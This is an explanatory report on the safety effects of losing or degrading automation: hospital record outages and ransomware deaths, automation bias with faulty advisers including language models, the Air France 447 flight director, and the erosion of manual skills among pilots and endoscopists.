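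Errors are harder to count. Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 reports of safety events and found 76 that explicitly described an event during an outage. Davis writes in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says* that about half involved the laboratory and that identifying patients was the largest problem. The 76 reports show where things go wrong but not how often, because outages take up a small part of the year and staff who are struggling with paper may not stop to file a report, especially if the reporting system is down too.

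An absence of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety. An English hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks and recorded no harm to patients. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) then interviewed its staff for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, and the staff disagreed strongly about how close the hospital had come to a serious incident. The hospital had formal guidance, but people mostly relied on informal workarounds.

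*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and listed 132 kinds of harm or risk. In one study, laboratory staff reported that more specimens arrived with incorrect names or case numbers. In others, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine their results into an overall estimate, and most were qualitative accounts of a single attack.

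### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals block access to computers and demand payment to restore it. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38% among patients already there when an attack began. Straw and colleagues add that the study attributes 69 to 76 deaths of Medicare patients to the attacks.

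An earlier manuscript, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, explains the method in detail. It covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients discharged in the five weeks before. They made the same comparison at other hospitals in the same state, excluding the attacked hospital's neighbours, which might have taken in its patients. The difference between the two comparisons is the estimated effect of the attack. In a second version, they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group.

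The size of the effect depended on the comparison. The death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points relative to hospitals in the same state, or about eight extra deaths per 1,000 patients, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The rise was 1.2 points relative to hospitals attacked later. It was larger still, between 1.28 and 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption was causing the deaths.

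The manuscript reports no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Part of the effect could therefore be a change in where people died. For example, if an outage delays a dying patient's transfer to a hospice, the death counts as a hospital death. A severe attack would also cause more of these delays, so the pattern across attacks does not rule out this explanation.

Ransomware can also disable phones, scanners and drug pumps, sometimes for weeks, so the results don't show that losing records for 12 hours kills patients. No study here measures deaths in such short outages well enough to tell. Weaker evidence from England agrees with the American study. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that a greater impact from the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 was associated with a higher hospital mortality index that year. But hospitals with old computers may have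 had other problems that affected mortality.

### Fewer patients or more staff

According to McGlave and colleagues, emergency, inpatient and outpatient work fell by 17 to 25% in the first week of an attack, and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. This is load shedding, but a hospital can't turn away patients already in its beds. The number of clinicians providing care did not noticeably change.

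Cutting admissions by a fifth may not offset the extra work of using paper. If paper makes each patient's care take 50% longer, 80% of the usual patients create 120% of the normal work (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). The same staff would then have to work a fifth faster, leave tasks undone or let patients wait. To keep the workload per staff member normal, the hospital would need to cut patient numbers by a third instead of a fifth, or keep the one-fifth cut and add a fifth more staff.

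Diversion also sends more patients to nearby hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced emergency visits, with no sign of more deaths among their inpatients. But *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, as summarised by Straw and colleagues, reported longer waits, more ambulances and more patients leaving early at neighbouring departments. Straw and colleagues also cite a study of cardiac arrests outside hospital, in which survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. Such a large fall in one area needs confirmation elsewhere. Diversion is harder in rural areas, where the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away than in cities.

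A care home can hardly reduce its workload, because its residents live there. It has to add staff, as some New Zealand homes did after a breach of MediMap, an online medicines management system. The Otago Daily Times reported a Christchurch care home nurse's account that handing out medicines using paper records took twice as many registered nurses per shift. The head of the Aged Care Association understood that residents everywhere were still receiving their medicines, though some homes might have needed extra qualified staff to double-check them. One nurse's account isn't enough to establish how much slower paper is in general, but both accounts suggest that safety depended on finding more staff.

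Suppose one nurse does a morning medication round for 40 residents in two hours, at three minutes each. If using paper records doubles the time, the round takes four hours, and the last residents get their morning dose when the midday one is nearly due. The nurse must then delay the midday dose or give it too soon after the morning one. Adding a second nurse brings the round back to two hours.

The MediMap breach also changed residents' records, including names, birth dates, allergies and whether a resident was alive. The company took the system offline while it investigated. Staff could easily disprove a false record of death by seeing the resident, but to check an allergy they needed an older printout, the pharmacy, the family or a resident who remembered.

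### Entering the paper records afterwards

When the system comes back, the electronic record has a gap that only the paper record can fill. If a nurse gave a patient a strong painkiller at six o'clock and recorded it on paper, the screen may still show that dose as due at seven, and a colleague who trusts the screen could give it again. The period after the system returns can therefore be more dangerous than the outage, because staff now have two incomplete records and the electronic one looks official.

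Copying paper records into the computer after an outage may take longer than many hospitals expect. A ward of 30 patients with 20 entries each has 600 entries to copy after a night without computers. At one minute each, this takes ten hours, and an error rate of 1% would put six mistakes into the permanent record. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of laboratories in western Austria, explains that outages are hazardous because manual re-entry makes errors more likely and missing electronic checks make them harder to catch. It recommends a planned comparison of the paper and electronic records after every outage.

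The restored system may not be reliable either. In southern New Zealand, staff received an email at 8.16pm saying the problem was over, but the next day at least one application was still not loading data correctly. MediMap planned to bring homes back online in phases, starting with those where no current resident's details had been altered. It planned to confirm residents' details with the other homes before bringing them back.

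A backlog can contain whatever caused the failure. In August 2023, the flight plan that the software could not process stayed at the front of a queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. This went on for more than four hours, until the software's supplier helped them clear the plan from the front of the queue. A hospital can reduce this risk by checking the restored system with a few records before letting every ward enter its backlog.

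When the computers come back, new allergies, current prescriptions and the time of each patient's last dose have to be entered first, because they affect what a nurse does in the next hour. Routine observations from the night could be scanned and attached. Until someone has entered and checked the urgent items, the ward has to keep the paper chart at the bedside and treat it as the correct record. It also has to keep the extra staff, who are most likely to go home when the computers are working again.

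## What degraded automation does to the quality of decisions

An AI adviser that loses part of its data can often keep giving advice, and its users must decide whether to follow it. A calculation with invented figures shows how such advice can be worse than none.

Suppose a ship's officer working alone makes the right choice 80% of the time. With an AI adviser, the officer follows the advice in 70% of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and decides alone in the other 30%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the two together are right in 90.5% of cases:

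0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905

Then a link fails, the AI has to work from old data, and its accuracy drops to 65%. If the officer goes on following it as before, the result is 69.5%:

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.695

The officer would now make better decisions alone. Following the advice less often would reduce the loss, but following it in even 20% of cases would still lower accuracy to 77%. As long as the officer can't tell good advice from bad, the AI helps only when it is more accurate than the officer.

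An officer who can spot bad advice does much better. The table assumes that the officer never rejects good advice and, after spotting a mistake, decides alone with the usual 80% accuracy.

| Share of wrong advice the officer spots | Result when the AI is right 95% of the time | Result when the AI is right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Half | 91.9% | 79.3% |
| Four-fifths | 92.7% | 85.2% |

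Catching half of the bad advice adds 1.4 percentage points while the link works and 9.8 after it fails. After a failure, the officer has to catch about 54% of the bad advice to do as well as with no advice.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because a case that misleads the AI may also mislead the officer, especially if both rely on the same false position. If the officer spots half of the AI's mistakes but is right in only half of the cases where the AI is wrong, the result is 75.6% instead of 79.3%.

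### Pilots with faulty advisers

Most experiments on faulty advice used conventional software or simulated aids, so people may react differently to a modern AI. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) ran one of the earliest, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, with 30 airline pilots who used a computer tool to change a flight's route. In the simplest version, pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences, such as fuel use. In the most automated version, the computer also proposed a route.

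A tool that proposes plans contains a simplified model of the world and can be "brittle", meaning it works badly in situations its designers did not anticipate. Layton and colleagues studied pilots who thought aloud as they worked with such a tool, and found that its design strongly influenced both their reasoning and their plans. Pilots who saw a proposal early tended to explore fewer alternatives, which did the most harm when the proposal was poor.

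In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested how pilots used automated advice under time pressure. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who responds to the wrong one makes things worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do.

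Both displays helped when accurate. When inaccurate, either display left pilots doing worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with commands. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* attributes this mainly to pilots following the aid even when it contradicted the motion they could feel. Nine pilots per group is too few to estimate the loss precisely, but they were professionals, and the difference between the two displays was statistically significant.

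Ericka Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2007, in a simulated military task of matching weapons to targets. One aid organised the information, and three others helped make the decision to different degrees. Accurate advice improved performance, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without any aid, especially when the aid recommended a single best choice. When the aids were wrong, the decision aids did more harm than the information aid. This difference was clearest when the aids were more reliable overall, presumably because people had more reason to trust them.

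These results fit the lumberjack meta-analysis, in which losses grew once automation began selecting actions. But the status display protected pilots only partly, because "ice on the tail" is already a diagnosis. A pilot who accepts a wrong diagnosis can reason correctly from it and still take the wrong action.

### Checking without noticing

Dietrich Manzey and two colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology examined how people come to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 56 engineering students monitored the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking or blocked valve, they had to identify it, order the right repair and keep the oxygen level safe until the repair was complete.

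Fourteen students did all of this by hand, and the other 42 used one of three aids. The simplest named the fault, the next also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student approved them. The researchers told students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before acting on it.

Students with a diagnostic aid identified almost every fault correctly while the aid was right, compared with about 91% for students working by hand. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted it. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

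These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate such an aid has to be. Suppose people identify every fault when the aid is right and 57% of faults when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then 1 minus 0.43 times the share of the aid's diagnoses that are wrong. This falls to the manual group's 91% when about 21% of the diagnoses are wrong, so the aid has to be right about 79% of the time to match the manual group. The estimate does not account for people becoming warier once an aid has misled them.

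The three aids did not differ significantly in how many students they misled, unlike the two icing displays. This may be because the students had time to check, whereas the pilots had to react quickly. All three aids also named the fault, so every student began with a conclusion to accept or reject.

Checking did not always help. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down.

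A second experiment tested whether students misled by the aid had taken in what they looked at. In it, 88 students used the most automated aid, and the researchers stopped the simulation after a wrong diagnosis to ask what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had checked but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the flow was actually much lower. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

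With only eleven errors to analyse, the proportions are uncertain. Still, a rule that officers must check the raw data before accepting advice may catch fewer mistakes than its writers assume, because an officer can check the data and still see what the advice led them to expect.

Earlier experience of a failure helped more. Of the 44 students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two accepted a later wrong one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. After a single failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but even then they kept checking thoroughly. An employer could reproduce this cheaply by planting a mistake in training.

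In the last of the first experiment's five 40-minute blocks, the researchers withdrew the aids and every student worked by hand. Those who had used aids diagnosed faults as accurately as in their first manual block, and faster. The only sign of harm was that the group whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within its limits, while the other two aided groups improved. Losing the advice therefore did much less damage than receiving wrong advice, but the students had used it for only two hours. The researchers warn that withdrawal may do more harm in real jobs, where people rely on an aid for months or years.

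### A threshold near 70%

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies to find out how reliable a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm or fault detector, has to be before it helps. People's performance rose steadily with the aid's reliability. Below about 70% reliability, they generally did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more under heavy workload, when people depend more on the aid and have less time to check.

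The figure is an average across different tasks, so it can't serve as a pass mark for a particular system. In the calculation about the ship's officer, the break-even point was 80% if the officer spotted none of the system's mistakes, because the officer alone was right 80% of the time. For an officer who is right 60% of the time alone, it would be 60%, so advice that makes an expert's decisions worse may still improve a novice's.

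A system's average reliability is also a poor predictor of how it will perform after a failure. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time when its link works and 65% when it doesn't, and the link is down for 1% of the year. Its average accuracy over the year is 94.7%, well above a 70% threshold, but during the outage it falls below that threshold. To apply the threshold, an operator has to disconnect the AI's inputs in a test and measure its accuracy without them.

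### Wrong and withdrawn advice from language models

Language models present the same problem, but their advice is more fluent. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others.

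Training in AI evidently did not make the doctors immune to flawed recommendations. But no group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether those recommendations were worse than none. The doctors also had no sign that anything had changed, whereas a crew that knows a link has failed has some reason to be careful.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied high school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then lost access to it. The students did better while they had GPT-4, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. The students were learning the material for the first time, so the result applies more to trainees than to experienced crews. Neither study cut off an AI's data while people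 were relying on the AI, which would be the most relevant test for a broken link.

### Advice that came and went on Air France 447

When the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447, the pilots still had advice from the flight director. This system draws two crossbars on an airliner's main display, which a pilot flying by hand can follow to keep to a chosen height, climb rate or heading. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs almost second by second what the instruments displayed.

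| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The crossbars disappear |
| 12 to 16 seconds | The crossbars are back, set for the cruising height |
| 21 to 31 seconds | They are back again, set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute |
| 37 to 38 and 42 to 95 seconds | They are back, set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
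| 100 seconds | The stall warning stops, with the aircraft still stalled |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying, for 61 seconds at most. By then he had pulled the nose up, the aircraft had climbed almost 3,000 feet and lost much of its speed, and the wings were beginning to stall. Neither copilot worked out what was happening, even after the correct data returned.

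The flight director's crossbars reappeared automatically whenever its inputs met its conditions again, but the autopilot stayed off until somebody pressed a button. When the crossbars came back after 21 seconds, they had changed from holding a height to holding a climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. They now guided the pilot to continue a climb that nobody had planned. Small text at the top of the display showed the new setting, but neither pilot mentioned it.

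The stall warning had a different fault. It depends on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the aircraft's computers reject that measurement when the measured speed is below 60 knots. In the deep stall the readings fell below that speed, so the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. BEA found that the pilot apparently reacted at least twice by raising the nose, after which the warning stopped. The captain returned to the cockpit just as the warning first stopped.

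Several computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the central screen listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and some flight protections. The second copilot tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another source of speed data, but the original source was about to recover, so the switch delayed the return of a correct reading.

### What the investigators established and what others added

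The flight recorders recorded the movements of the aircraft and its controls, the cockpit sounds and the left-hand speed display. They did not record the crossbars, so BEA calculated their positions from other data, with varying precision. BEA also found that neither copilot called for the unreliable-speed procedure, which includes switching off the flight director, or mentioned the stall warning.

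The investigators could only infer what the pilots were thinking. They thought the pilot who was flying had probably tried to follow the crossbars and may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, but they could not be sure the crew had followed the crossbars during the stall warning. The pilot had begun raising the nose before the crossbars first showed a climb, so the crossbars did not prompt the nose-up input, though they may well have prolonged it.

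Later accounts are sometimes more certain than BEA's. In *The Autopilot Problem*, an essay for computer security professionals, Draeger (2023) states that the pilots did not know they had lost the system that prevents a stall. BEA suggested only that the pilot flying may not have been fully aware of the loss. His colleague had read out the change in the flight controls within seconds.

The courts have disagreed about who was to blame. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Each must pay the maximum fine of €225,000. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court reasoned that the companies could have prevented the crash by acting sooner on known risks,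 including icing of the speed probes and inadequate pilot training. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus points out that the judgment contradicts a 2023 acquittal and announces an appeal to France's highest court.

The court ruled on criminal responsibility, while BEA's investigations are not meant to assign blame, so the ruling doesn't change the sequence of events. BEA's account also gives little reason to think these pilots were unusually poor. In earlier incidents with false speed readings, other crews had tended to dismiss the stall warning as a false alarm, and the investigators thought more crews might do the same.

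### Showing the age and source of data

A crew can judge advice better if they know how old its data is and where it came from. Suppose an AI recommends flying through a gap ten nautical miles wide between two storms, using a weather picture that is 20 minutes old. If one of the storms is moving into the gap at 30 knots, it has moved ten nautical miles in those 20 minutes and closed the gap. The pilot can work this out if the picture is labeled with its age.

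The age shown on a recommendation has to be the age of its oldest essential input, not the time since the AI produced it. In June 2012 the NTSB warned pilots about this problem in weather radar pictures transmitted to the cockpit. The age shown was the time since a computer had assembled the picture from many radars, and the radar data in it could be 15 to 20 minutes older than that. A pilot who trusted the label could fly into a storm that appeared to be miles away.

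Labelling each reading with its source lets an officer see whether two readings that agree come from different instruments. On Flight 447, a message that the three speed measurements disagreed would have pointed the pilots towards the right procedure. BEA recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning for this. The case for labelling data with its age and source rests mostly on accidents and on reasoning like this, which can't show how often busy people would read the labels.

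In a study published by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter in 2006, 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall, and the others had a display that continually updated the aid's confidence in its diagnosis. Pilots with the display had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it seemed wrong.

Showing people an AI's confidence may not improve their decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, it helped people judge when to trust the AI, but the joint decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks so they can correct its mistakes. The confidence figure can also be far too high after an input fails, as with the 98% safety estimate for the ship whose position receiver was failing.

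### Showing information before recommendations

Both the icing and targeting experiments support giving people information and leaving the choice to them. In 2022, the National Academies similarly judged that AI that helps people understand a situation is the most useful kind and the least likely to leave them out of the loop. Recommendations may help if people can easily see the basis for them, but they may still bias the decision. The National Academies also pointed out that a more transparent system helps only once somebody is looking at it.

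No instrument on Flight 447 directly showed the pilots the angle between the wing and the air, which would have been the most useful information. BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an instrument that shows it. A pilot who saw an angle of 40 degrees might have recognised a stall even with the stall warning silent, but BEA did not test this.

A designer can also change when people see an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept one. In one, people made their own decision first and could then revise it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these methods than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. The delay would also be unacceptable in a cockpit when the crew has only seconds to act, but a ship's officer choosing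 a course around a storm would have plenty of time.

### Withdrawing advice that the system can't support

When an AI can identify which of its recommendations depend on a failed input, it can withhold those and keep giving the rest. To extend the first calculation, suppose the AI's 65% accuracy after the failure is an average over two kinds of case. In 60% of cases, the lost data doesn't matter and the AI is still right 95% of the time. In the other 40%, the lost data matters and the AI is right only 20% of the time.

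If the AI withholds its advice in the second kind of case, the officer decides those alone:

0.6 × 0.905 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.863

The result is 86.3%, compared with 69.5% if the AI keeps advising on everything and 80% if it is switched off. This assumes that the officer is equally good at both kinds of case and that the AI sorts them perfectly. Experiments support part of the argument, since people lost less accuracy when advice disappeared than when it was wrong. But the experiments have mostly tested advice on every question or on none, rather than advice that stops on some questions and continues on others.

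Air France Flight 447 shows how withdrawing automated guidance can go wrong. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back, and the BEA, the French accident investigator, thought this probably made them more credible, because a pilot would take their return as a sign that they were valid. It recommended that regulators review whether the crew should have to switch the crossbars back on, which would prompt the crew to look at the new setting. It also recommended that the flight director either disappear or give suitable guidance when the stall warning sounds.

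European regulators took a similar approach to the autopilot. In December 2010, EASA instructed crews who had lost reliable airspeed not to reconnect it until the readings had been consistent for 30 seconds. The delay screens out intermittent data, but it keeps the crew flying by hand for half a minute longer.

When a system loses its data, it can withhold recommendations, but it needs to show that it can no longer judge the danger, because people tend to read a silent warning system as "all clear". For example, if a ship's last known position is more than a few minutes old, an AI ashore could withhold its course advice and replace its shallow-water alarm with a notice that it is no longer checking the depth.

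## Whether manual skills last when they are rarely used

When a link fails or an AI withholds its advice, someone has to do the work by hand, perhaps for the first time in years. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that unused skills would fade, and later studies suggest that some fade much faster than others. A ship's officer who loses the satellite position has to control the ship by hand, such as by holding a heading with the wheel, and read raw instruments, such as a compass or depth sounder, without a computer to combine them. The officer also has to work out where the ship is, what has failed and what to do next.

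In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and doing mental arithmetic. Airline pilots today, by contrast, fly often but leave much of the work to automation.

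### Sixteen pilots with the automation switched off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director's guidance, then by hand from raw instruments. In other trials they navigated by radio beacons, without the flight computer and its map, and dealt with instrument faults after the researchers disabled the warnings.

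| Skill | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Flying an arrival by hand with the flight director | Pilots missed 23% of assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot |
| Reading raw instruments | Flying an arrival by hand without the flight director | Pilots missed 15% of assigned speeds |
| Working out the position | Navigating by radio beacons | 15 of 16 pilots made at least one significant error |
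| Working out what has failed | Flying with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

The differences in how often pilots missed assigned speeds during the arrival could be due to chance. When pilots broke off a landing, they missed 38% of assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle, but 6% when flying by raw instruments. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots may not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot. If so, a partly automated aircraft can be harder to fly than one with no automation.

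The navigation errors were more serious. Almost every pilot could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Without a map display, a pilot has to build a mental picture of the aircraft's position and keep updating it, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

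Nearly all the pilots noticed the instrument faults, but many did not investigate them. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check another, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

The experiment shows that these pilots were weak at the thinking tasks, but it doesn't show that they had once been better, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers and there was no comparison group that had kept practising. The copilot was also told not to point out mistakes, and a real colleague would probably have caught some of them.

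During the flights, the researchers asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their thinking skills by following what the automation does. But the same result would appear if some pilots were less attentive than others, whatever the automation does to their skills.

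### Recent practice and long experience

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared how precisely 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers flew. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours but had made only 3.4 landings each in the past month, against 16.6 for the first officers. Near the end of a simulated night flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to land by hand from raw instruments.

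Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow. The captains' typical deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers'. But the captains were also 20 years older on average, and they flew a simulated Airbus A340, more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) partly separated these explanations in *Flying the Needles*. They tested 126 pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. The airline's pilots were chosen at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Fleet predicted precision better than rank did, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience or time since flight school. Age is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though the effect of fleet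 is still hard to separate from that of aircraft type.

The two teams set different standards, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Casner's finding that hand skills last. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the licensing limit in the German study is normally about half that. Pilots can become less precise long before they lose control. The looser standard is probably more relevant to a crew that only has to land safely after a failure.

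Pilots may not notice the decline. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on raw instruments, and they performed below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had overrated their skills. An airline that lets pilots decide when they need practice may therefore miss those who need it most.

### Finding polyps without AI

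The best-known evidence about modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

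With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was about three points higher than their rate without AI in the same months, but no higher than their rate before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may similarly exaggerate the benefit of AI, if the doctors in them do worse without AI than they used to. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

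The study cannot prove that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

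The change in patients' ages is too small to explain the 6-point fall in detection on its own. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, a gap of 20.8 points. The share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points (6 ÷ 20.8) to account for the whole drop, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for this. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI in the same months would have helped.

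Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without AI because they had come to rely on it. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

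### Two studies that found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

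| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths. The effect on the less experienced doctors is harder to judge because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

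Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A broken link is closer to the Polish case, since people lose the AI without warning after using it the day before. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have given it little attention and relied on it little.

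Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in doctors' detection without AI over three years at a Japanese centre where half of the rooms had it. However, doctors can improve a good deal in three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that developers of the AI were on the research team and that none of the doctors were beginners.

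Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the evidence of harm from relying on medical AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy, where experienced doctors can apparently keep their skills after using AI, but it is still unclear whether they perform as well when the AI fails.

### Staff who never learned the manual method

All of these studies tested people who had learned to work without the automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if flight schools cut back on basic instrument flying. A refresher may be enough for an expert who has forgotten a skill, but someone who never learned it needs a full course and a teacher who knows it.

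The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. Many officers who graduated in between had never learned the method.

A workforce can lose a manual skill through staff turnover even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a control centre has 40 controllers who all learned to work without flight data. Each year the three longest-serving retire, and their replacements train only on the automated system. After seven years, 21 of the 40 have never worked by hand, and the centre may not discover this until the link fails.

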